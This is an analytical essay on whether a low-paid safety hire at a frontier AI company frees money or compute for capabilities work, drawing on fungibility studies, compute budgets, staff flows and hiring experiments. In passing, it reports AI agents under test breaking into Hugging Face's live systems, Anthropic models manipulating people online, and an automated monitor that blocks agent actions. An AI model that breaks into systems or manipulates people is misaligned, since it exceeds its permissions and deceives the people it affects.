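Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, replied that few of the 26 companies in the sample were short of cash. Cash flow rose at six of the 26. DuPont cut capital spending by $309 million even though its cash flow grew by more than $750 million. The companies' combined holdings of cash and securities increased by more than a quarter, and more than half bought back their own shares. Schnure argued that most cut investment because they saw fewer projects worth paying for. That could explain why the companies invested less overall, but it is less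 clear why investment in their non-oil businesses fell behind that of other businesses in the same industries.

The two economists disagree about whether cash was the binding constraint. The same question applies to an AI company, because money saved on a safety hire does little for capabilities work unless the company is short of cash.

In *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, Shin and Stulz (1996) found that investment by the smallest division of a diversified firm rose and fell with the cash flow of the other divisions. The link was stronger in firms with a lot of debt. A small safety team may likewise depend heavily on how the rest of the company is doing, and a bad year for an AI company's products might shrink its safety budget. The worry about safety hires is that money will move the other way, from a small team to a much larger one, where an extra $0.3 million would be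 hard to notice.

These studies measured spending on things like buildings and equipment, which is closer to computing power than to salaries. Companies may divide chips among teams separately from cash, in which case a researcher who accepts lower pay frees no chips. A researcher who runs the same safety experiments on half as many chips could free some for capabilities work, even at a company with plenty of cash. Whether the capabilities teams get those chips depends on whether the safety team has a fixed allocation.

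### Subsidies for research

Governments subsidise companies' research to increase it. If a company receives a dollar and cuts its own research spending by a dollar, fungibility is 100%, which economists call full crowding out. If it leaves its own spending unchanged, fungibility is zero. If it spends more of its own money, perhaps because the subsidy makes a larger project possible, fungibility is negative.

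Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, combined 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies from 25 studies and 251 estimates for tax credits. Only 8.4% of the subsidy estimates showed crowding out. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish statistically significant results, they found that a dollar of either kind of support led companies to add about 7.5 cents of their own, which makes fungibility slightly negative.

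Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and also concluded that public support mostly adds to companies' research spending rather than crowding it out, though the published evidence may be biased towards positive results. But individual estimates vary a lot. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, earlier reviews found either no extra private spending or some crowding out in about 40–45% of estimates.

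These findings may be less reassuring for safety researchers than they look, because the studies could miss the shift that critics worry about. Safety and capabilities work both count as research. Suppose an AI company received a $1 million subsidy for safety and moved $1 million of its own money from safety to capabilities. Its own research spending would be unchanged, so an economist looking at the total would find no crowding out, even though the subsidy had in effect paid for capabilities work.

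Fornaro describes a study of Chinese firms that responded to a tax incentive partly by relabelling other expenses as research. An AI company that wanted to look careful could similarly count ordinary product testing as safety work, which would raise its reported safety budget without adding any safety work.

Tax credits also differ from a single cheap hire in that they make each additional research project cheaper, which gives a company a reason to do more research. The profession-wide discount would have the same effect.

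### A plausible range

The more precise estimates run from slightly below zero for research subsidies to about 100% for farm loans, but most fall between zero and 80%. Zero to 80% is a sensible starting range for a saving on a safety researcher. If companies behave like school districts, fungibility may be near the bottom of that range until managers next set the budget and higher afterwards. At those rates, between nothing and $240,000 of a $300,000 saving would join the company's general funds, if the company would otherwise have paid full price for the same work.

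The range is only a rough guide, because none of these studies tracked what a company did with money it saved on one employee. A candidate would learn more from finding out which budget rule a particular company uses than from any of these averages.

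## Safety spending, staffing and computing power at AI companies

Frontier companies rarely reveal how they set their safety budgets, so outsiders have estimated the size of those budgets by counting employees or publications. In September 2026 Anthropic released its own figure, for computing power. These figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals.

### Staff

Parmy Olson's comparison with a transatlantic flight is based on an employee count. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of Olson's Bloomberg column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%. Olson called it "a rough estimate". Mentat reports that Olson did not define a safety job or disclose the counting method.

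The definition of "safety team" matters because alignment researchers, policy advisers, staff who enforce rules on users and people who attack models to find weaknesses do very different jobs. A company with 50 alignment researchers and 150 people enforcing its rules has a safety team of either 50 or 200, depending on whether the enforcement staff are included.

The combined figure also covers companies with very different numbers of safety staff. Mentat cites reports of two or three at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If those numbers used Olson's definition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had only about 170 between them. That seems low for two companies with well-known safety teams, so the definitions probably differed.

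Headcounts don't include safety work done by software. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has an automated system that checks what its AI agents are about to do. In August 2026, it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further checks, and people review only about 50 of them.

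Many of the 11,000 employees do no research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the jobs the companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. If a fifth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, safety staff would make up 17% of the researchers.

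Denain and Hutcheson gave no separate figure for safety jobs and warned that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Their figures still give some idea of where money not spent on safety might go. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3% of its total, so it was advertising roughly 700 jobs, about 50 of them in research. A company hiring in those proportions might well spend the money on another salesperson, who would help capabilities work only indirectly, by bringing in revenue that later pays for chips.

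### Publications and grades

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated safety's share of published research. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if the model put that probability above 50%, then fitted a curve to show how each company's share had changed over time.

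Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke advised discounting the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because listing a paper in an index differs from posting on the company's website. OpenAI also seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it posted. The method gives every publication the same weight, whether it took two weeks or two years, and the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Even so, Finke thought people judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

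Readers of Finke's post pointed out further problems. Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes a lot of its safety research. Companies also seldom publish research that improves their best models. They more readily publish safety findings and unrelated science, and Google DeepMind does a great deal of such science. One reader doubted that anyone could answer the question from public data.

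This secrecy could badly distort the shares. If a company did 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and published 50 of each, safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. The fall at Anthropic may mean that it does relatively less safety research or, as Finke suggested, that the people who build its products have started writing about them more.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as technical safety research and external testing. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+. The institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with reports of a team of two or three people. A year earlier, in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity", but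 it did not repeat this in its key recommendations in 2026. None of the 37 indicators measures spending or headcount, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more without hiring anyone.

### Computing power

Frontier companies spend so much on computing power that how they divide it may reveal more about their priorities than staff numbers do. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish this division. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes one of the company's reasons, which is that computing power is among the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify.

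Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12%. A single week may be unrepresentative, since one large training run would lower safety's share. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Safety's share of researchers could therefore be well over 6%.

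The figure also depends on where Anthropic drew the line between safety and capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define this line in a way that a law or voluntary limit could use. They thought the boundary was too fuzzy to classify every activity perfectly, and preferred to count doubtful activities as capabilities work because companies might relabel their work to get around a limit. A rule this strict might put Anthropic's figure below 6%.

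In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. Some of that paid for answering customers' requests. If half went to research and development, a rough guess is that safety's 6% was worth $300 million in those three months, or $1.2 billion a year. Even shared among 300 safety researchers, that would be $4 million each a year.

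A new safety researcher might therefore affect capabilities work more through the chips they use than through their pay. Each hire would slow that work if it increased the safety team's share of the chips.

### Is Anthropic short of cash?

The $0.3 million saving in the invented example would do little for a company with plenty of cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. The sale would raise more money for Anthropic because it included new shares as well as those sold by existing owners.

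Salaries are tiny next to these sums. In early 2026 OpenAI filled a safety job it had advertised at $555,000 a year, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). Anthropic's cash could pay about 236,000 people that salary for a year. At its summer rate, Anthropic spends $555,000 on computing power about every seven minutes.

The saving could be larger for a top researcher or engineer. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) mentions reports of packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. If someone who could get that much elsewhere accepted $1 million, the company would save up to $9 million, enough to buy about two hours of computing at the same rate.

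Over a longer period, cash could become the binding constraint if Anthropic's revenue and new investment don't cover its commitments. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash, and expects it to need more. Even if cash ran short, $0.3 million would be less than one part in two million of those commitments.

There may also be no single binding constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress depends on labour and computing power together:

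progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Research progress requires both chips and researchers with ideas to test on them. In this model, progress is 37% faster if computing power alone doubles and 46% faster if labour alone doubles. Suppose Anthropic uses $20 billion worth of computing power a year for research, and a safety hire's low pay lets it buy another $300,000 worth. Progress would speed up by about 0.0007%, so a year's work would finish about three and a half minutes early.

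Hiring someone for safety would help capabilities work far more if it saved the company from moving a capabilities engineer to the safety team. If the company has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, keeping one of them on capabilities would let it finish the year's work almost five hours early, about 80 times the effect of the money. The true figure may be smaller, because AI counts as labour in the model and Claude already led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. Still, for a candidate who worries about freeing resources, whether the company would otherwise fill the post from its capabilities teams matters more than what the job pays.

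### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In principle, a company could keep resources from being moved to capabilities work by reserving a share for safety. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control much more powerful AI systems. Company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike led the team.

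OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to Jeremy Kahn's reporting in *Fortune*, which Lazzaro cites. Within a year of the team's creation, both its leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that safety at the company "has taken a backseat to shiny products".

The promise resembled the fixed safety budget in the earlier table, but managers could still withhold the computing power. In the flypaper studies, the money reached the officials who spent it. Much of the promised computing power apparently never reached the team, which had little means of forcing the company to provide it.

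The main effect of the broken promise was probably to lower the direct value of joining, since researchers who joined to use those chips would have done less than they expected. Whether it also sped up capabilities research depends on how many of the chips OpenAI used for that research rather than for running its products. The broken promise is poor evidence that hiring safety researchers frees up resources, because OpenAI could have withheld the chips however many people it hired.

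Even a company that keeps such a promise may give less than it seems to offer. If the promise covers 20% of the chips the company has on a certain date, and its computing power then triples in a year, those chips will be less than 7% of the total. OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing at about that rate, according to You's estimate. The 20% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing only.

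As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its managers can therefore spend more on safety than is profitable, but they aren't required to spend any particular amount.

### The security incidents of 2026

The equal-returns model predicts that companies will spend more on safety after a public failure. One rough test is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the platform's live systems.

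Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that hundreds of agents were involved. Benton also mentioned Anthropic models that had manipulated people on the internet, and thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Benton believes competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

Both companies took new safety measures in the following weeks. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. The pause came after security researchers rated the model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under OpenAI's own system for judging dangerous abilities. Some business customers lost access in the middle of their work.

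Amodei's September essay urged companies to slow down and gave the Hugging Face breach as one of two reasons, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Days later, Anthropic published three measures of the speed of its internal AI development and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data to verify its safety practices.

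The timing fits the theory, but the breach may not have caused all of this. Voss links OpenAI's pause to the rating, not to Hugging Face. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to build its own successors, which would have worried Anthropic even without a breach. The news also reached every frontier company at about the same time, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with.

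In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared agreed danger limits. OpenAI paused a month later, even though it had become less willing to promise to do so. Its written promises had also been a poor predictor of its actions in 2023, when it promised more for safety than it delivered.

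These events suggest that the amount of usefulness a company will give up for safety, which Redwood Research calls its safety budget, can rise within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about where the money for one hire comes from. Managers may reconsider the whole budget after a breach because it changes what they believe about the danger and about how customers and regulators will react, whereas hiring one more researcher doesn't change those beliefs. When a company stops a training run, outsiders can't tell whether it uses the spare chips for safety tests, for customers or for other capabilities experiments.

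A researcher whose findings persuaded managers to pause for a day could slow capabilities work by much more than the researcher's low pay speeds it up. At Anthropic's summer rate of spending, leaving a tenth of its computing power idle for one day would waste about $11 million, or 36 times the $0.3 million saved through low pay.

An outsider would need to see how managers used the budget when a candidate accepted, and when a similar candidate declined, to know where the money for a hire comes from. The closest evidence on record is a small change Anthropic made to its published safety goals in May 2026. It postponed the first phase of a project called "Moonshot R&D" from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for another goal that it thought would do more for safety. This shift between safety projects is consistent with a fixed safety budget, but it is weak evidence for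 one, because a list of changes to safety goals would be expected to show such shifts and might never show transfers between the safety and capabilities teams.

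## Staff movements between AI companies

An extra capabilities engineer could help a frontier company much more than the money it would save by not hiring one safety researcher. Technical staff have been moving towards Anthropic, the company best known for safety, as would be expected if a safety reputation attracts such engineers. But Anthropic has also been growing fast, making popular models and paying people partly in shares that have risen sharply in value, any of which could explain the moves.

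### Arrivals and departures

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses technical careers. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results. In 2025 Anthropic gained 22 of these people for each one it lost, while OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta gained 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of gains to losses fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

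A high ratio can mean that few people want to leave, or just that the company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10 of them. One ends the year with 110, so it must have hired 20, and its ratio is 2. The other ends with 200, so it hired 110, and its ratio is 11. Their researchers were equally likely to leave. In general:

arrivals per departure = 1 + (growth rate ÷ leaving rate)

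Zeki estimates that since 2022 the number of researchers and engineers has grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If those averages held in 2025, then for every 100 people on staff at the start of the year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic but kept its own leaving rate, it would have hired about 8 people for each one who left. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap between OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 and Anthropic's 22. It may also explain some of the difference in leaving rates, because people seldom quit in their first few months and most of Anthropic's staff would have been new.

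SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that studies careers through public profiles such as those on LinkedIn, avoided this problem by checking how many recruits were still at a company two years after joining. Later that year, its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) compared the number of engineers each company hired with the number it lost. OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, gives the exact ratios.

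| Company | Arrivals per departure, Zeki | Engineers hired per engineer lost, SignalFire | Recruits still there after two years, SignalFire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (all of Google) | 78% |

Anthropic comes first on every measure, but its lead ranges from very large to slight. The ratio of 2.68 is hard to believe, because a company growing by 152% a year at that ratio would lose about 90 people for every 100 it started with, which doesn't fit with keeping 80% of its recruits for two years. Zeki and SignalFire probably count different jobs over different periods.

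Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). The company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*), so the rate is based on roughly a hundred people, and its two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to about two of them. Many came from the AI safety community, so their loyalty is little evidence of whether a capabilities engineer without that background would join today.

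DeepMind's 78% retention rate may be partly due to its contracts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that DeepMind bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave and pays them during that time.

### Who goes where

Moves between two particular companies are better evidence of where people prefer to work. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These ratios don't show how many people moved, since 8 to 1 could mean 16 people against two or 800 against 100.

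OpenAI had more people who could leave than Anthropic did, but it also had more jobs to fill. In 2023 it grew from 375 employees to 770, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. OpenAI ended the year with 2.6 times as many people and had added 1.8 times as many jobs. If moves depended only on these numbers, about 1.4 people would have gone to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI. If SignalFire had already adjusted for the number of people at each company, as its wording suggests, the expected ratio would be even lower. Size and growth therefore leave most of the 8 to 1 ratio unexplained.

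Zeki's figures for people leaving DeepMind show a weaker preference for Anthropic. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July, according to Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*. At the growth rates Zeki gives, Anthropic would have added about 1.4 times as many jobs as OpenAI over a year. That alone would have brought it about 19% of the leavers, compared with OpenAI's 14%. Anthropic's safety reputation, models and shares together would then explain at most the remaining six percentage points. The comparison is rough because the headcounts include salespeople and the growth rates don't.

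Meta attracted nearly as many people leaving DeepMind as Anthropic did, largely with money. Fortune (2025) described pay packages of $100 million. Meta lacked Anthropic's reputation for caution, and Jackson mentions its explicit chatbots and privacy violations. A company can evidently recruit top researchers without looking safe if it pays enough. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers and said that several Anthropic employees had turned them down, though at least two engineers reportedly accepted. Those who stayed may have cared about Anthropic's purpose, but they also held shares that were rising quickly in value.

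Many of the people changing companies work on capabilities. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of those leaving DeepMind and 15.6% of those joining it. But neither Zeki nor SignalFire counts safety researchers separately from capabilities researchers. Although safety researchers are a small minority at every company, they could be a large share of the people who leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

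### Shares, models and morale

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan why colleagues were leaving. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Nolan did not report safety as one of the reasons.

Early shares can be worth a great deal if a company's value rises after someone joins. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). DeepMind's parent company was already on the stock market, so DeepMind staff could get a chance at unlisted shares by moving to OpenAI or Anthropic, but not by staying. This is a good explanation for people leaving DeepMind, but a weaker one for people leaving OpenAI, who already had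 a chance at unlisted shares and would have had to expect Anthropic's to rise faster.

SignalFire's comparison of the AI companies covers 2023 and 2024, while the Fortune (2025) report on Anthropic's preparations to list dates from December 2025. A planned listing can't easily explain moves made a year or two earlier, although people often join young companies hoping for one.

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its status as a fashionable start-up, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of Claude among software developers. Engineers may want to work on a product they already use. In a 2025 article, Nolan added that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers, citing Jan Leike's move from OpenAI. But Leike is a safety researcher, so his move doesn't show whether capabilities researchers also care about an employer's safety record.

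Anthropic may even lose some potential capabilities staff because of its focus on safety. One of its recruiters said in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that the company turns away even top candidates who don't care about its mission. If so, that could help explain why 88% of people offered technical jobs there accept. A company that makes offers mainly to enthusiasts will have a high acceptance rate, even if its mission puts off many other good engineers.

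DeepMind's troubles also have internal causes. In 2025 it tightened its internal review of research and began delaying publication of some strategically sensitive papers by six months. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Such complaints help explain why people leave, but they are less useful for explaining why people choose Anthropic, which also sells products and keeps much of its research private. Someone who mainly wanted to publish might do better to start a company or join a university.

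### OpenAI after its safety researchers left

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. By August, Fortune (2024) had reported a former employee's account of an exodus of researchers who worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, including co-founder John Schulman. If a company needed a safety reputation to hire capabilities staff, OpenAI should have struggled to hire them after 2024.

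OpenAI grew from 770 employees before the departures to more than 3,000 in November 2025, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with many of the new jobs in engineering and research. Zeki's ratio of 5.7 for 2025 shows that OpenAI's research and engineering staff was also growing.

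This is good evidence against a large effect, but such rapid growth could hide a small one. If damage to its reputation had put off 5% of OpenAI's recruits, the company would have hired over a hundred fewer people by late 2025. OpenAI may also have had to pay more to keep staff who no longer trusted it on safety. Nolan reported that it had offered bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in shares, to stop people joining Sutskever's new company. But demand for AI researchers was pushing up pay across the industry, so OpenAI might have made the same offers anyway.

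The departures were also a much bigger change than one person declining a job, so a single refusal would hardly have slowed OpenAI's hiring.

### Before and after a change in reputation

To isolate the effect of a safety reputation, a researcher would need an event that changed it while pay, shares, models and vacancies stayed roughly the same. They could then compare how many capabilities engineers moved between two companies in the months before and after. Moves to a third company would help show whether something else had changed across the industry. The researcher would also need to know where recruits came from, since hiring an engineer slows a rival only if the engineer worked there.

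Anthropic's dispute with the American government might help show why engineers join the company. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute may have made Anthropic look more principled while threatening its sales, so if more engineers had joined soon afterwards, better business prospects would have been a less likely reason. But within four months the company had raised $65 billion, which also gave engineers a strong financial reason to join.

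Anthropic was popular by then. Gergely (2026) reported in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that about 35% of coaching requests at interviewing.io, which prepares engineers for job interviews, were for Anthropic and 16% were for OpenAI. Gergely suggested that Anthropic's seemingly principled stance had given it a "halo effect". Interviewing.io began offering coaching for frontier companies only in 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025, before the dispute. SignalFire (2026) did not update its 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 ratios, but described how the staffing of AI companies had come to resemble that of older technology firms.

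OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics left in August 2026, but their departures are an even less useful test because the company's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left in the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Engineers who were put off by the upheaval might have been worried about the business rather than about safety.

Other events could test the rival explanations. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. If many leave once they can sell their shares, money was probably a large part of why they stayed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. If engineers kept moving from OpenAI to Anthropic at the same rate during those months,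 model quality would look less important. Neither result would show that safety was the reason.

Leike's 2024 move from OpenAI to Anthropic comes closest to showing the effect of a single safety hire, because it was public and many engineers would have heard of it. But Leike criticised OpenAI when leaving, so even with monthly figures it would be difficult to separate any recruits Leike attracted to Anthropic from those OpenAI drove away.

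## Surveys and field experiments on why people choose an employer

Records of staff moves show where engineers went, but a safety reputation is only one of many possible reasons they chose an employer. Researchers have tried to learn what people look for in an employer by asking them, by comparing pay at different firms, and by telling only some applicants about a firm's good works. Most of this evidence comes from outside the AI industry.

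### What students and researchers say

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer science students and recent graduates about their job searches in Canada and the United States. The survey received 129 complete or partial responses. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the top priority. Pay had an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six listed considerations, at 5.01.

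An average like this is consistent with a minority having strong feelings. The average would still be 5.01 if one student in ten had put ethics first and the others averaged about 5.5. Such a minority could matter a good deal, because a company gains a recruit whenever its reputation changes one person's mind.

Abdalla and colleagues also asked students about five worries: military uses of their work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasions of privacy and harm to mental health. They didn't ask about AI safety as one of these worries. The researchers showed students who had applied to a company involved in something that worried them examples of what the company had done. Only 55% of these students then said they were less likely to apply there. Others said that pay and prestige mattered more, that all large companies do such things, or that someone else would take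 the job anyway.

The sample is too small to represent computer science students in general. People who answer unpaid surveys also tend to be more socially engaged than average, so students as a whole may care even less about ethics than these did. On the other hand, many of the Canadians were desperate for any job, while an experienced AI researcher with several offers can be choosier.

An older survey covered people more like those frontier companies compete to hire. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports responses from 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted in 2019, all of whom had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Among respondents, 68% thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority than it did, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal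 autonomous weapons.

The researchers also rated how far they trusted organisations to develop AI in the public interest. They trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft relatively highly, and ranked Facebook last among the American companies. Yet Facebook's parent company, Meta, later hired many researchers away from DeepMind by offering high pay. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it took place before Anthropic existed and before most people had used a chatbot.

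Jan Leike gave unusually clear reasons for moving to Anthropic. When resigning from OpenAI, Leike complained that it neglected safety, then said the new job was a chance "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro noted that the two jobs sounded almost identical, which makes it less likely that Leike moved for a more interesting role. But safety researchers also have a practical reason to prefer a company that takes safety seriously, since it is more likely to provide the chips and staff they need. Capabilities researchers can expect plenty of chips at either company, so a safety reputation matters to them mostly as a question of conscience.

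Lazzaro predicted that engineers might also avoid companies they thought reckless, for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. This would apply to capabilities researchers, but Lazzaro's main evidence was the resignation of safety researchers. Anthropic's founders are a better example, because they left OpenAI in 2020 thinking it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and then built frontier models. But they were starting a company, so no existing safety team had attracted them.

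### Telling applicants about an employer's good works

People may exaggerate their principles in a survey. Economists can avoid this problem by offering real jobs, telling a random half of the applicants something good about the employer, and comparing what the two halves do.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, first did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small jobs for pay. Burbano posed as a company and offered a one-minute task of interpreting an image. Some workers saw a message about the company's gifts to charity, while a control group did not. Each worker then said which payments between zero and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano picked a payment at random, and only workers who had agreed to that amount could do the task, so holding out for more couldn't raise a worker's pay and might lose them the job.

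The 342 workers who saw a charity message would accept 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents for the 92 who didn't. If the message had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The difference came almost entirely from workers with perfect ratings on earlier jobs. Without a message, they demanded about 7 cents more than other workers, but with one they demanded only about 1 cent more. This matters for AI companies because they compete hardest for the best people.

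For a second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring freelancers to enter data into a spreadsheet. The start-up told some applicants that it aimed to benefit the community and the environment. Those applicants bid an average of $73 for the job, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. The start-up received only 79 bids, and a few very high ones widened the gap. It shrank to about $33 when Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have impressed some applicants more than the social aims did.

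The start-up stated its intentions but gave no evidence that it acted on them. If a statement is enough to lower wage demands, a company that wants to pay engineers less can write one without hiring another safety researcher. AI researchers are harder to persuade this way, since many know people inside the companies and can ask whether the safety team has any influence.

Burbano thinks workers most likely accepted less because they took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well. In the first experiment, workers who saw it that way asked for almost 4 cents less than those who didn't, though this is only a correlation. An engineer with a written contract has less reason to worry about being paid than an anonymous online worker dealing with a stranger, but may still care whether managers keep their word. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised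 computing power could have worried capabilities researchers who were relying on other promises from the same managers.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job and how well they work. They set up a real data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details and received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Roughly half of the emails included four sentences saying that some of the firm's clients were charities and that the firm charged these clients only what the work cost. The table gives the share of people who then applied.

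| Email | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the charity sentences | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the charity sentences | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, three-quarters as much as the extra $4 did. The firm attracted almost as many applicants at $11 with the sentences as it did at $15 without them.

The firm hired 170 applicants, chosen at random within each group, to record details from street photographs for up to ten days. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that those who had read the charity sentences took 15% less time per photograph and were about 4% more accurate. They also worked about 20 minutes less per day. Each photograph cost the firm roughly 25% less because these workers did more in each paid hour.

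Good works also made people work faster once the firm had hired them. On alternate days, a message on the screen told every worker that the day's client was a charity. Workers finished each photograph about 24% faster on those days, with almost no loss of accuracy. A safety reputation could therefore help capabilities work even if it attracted nobody new, by making a company's existing engineers more willing to work hard.

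Both experiments compared an employer that mentioned good works with one that mentioned none, so they are better evidence for what a company would lose by having no safety team than for what it gains by hiring one more safety researcher.

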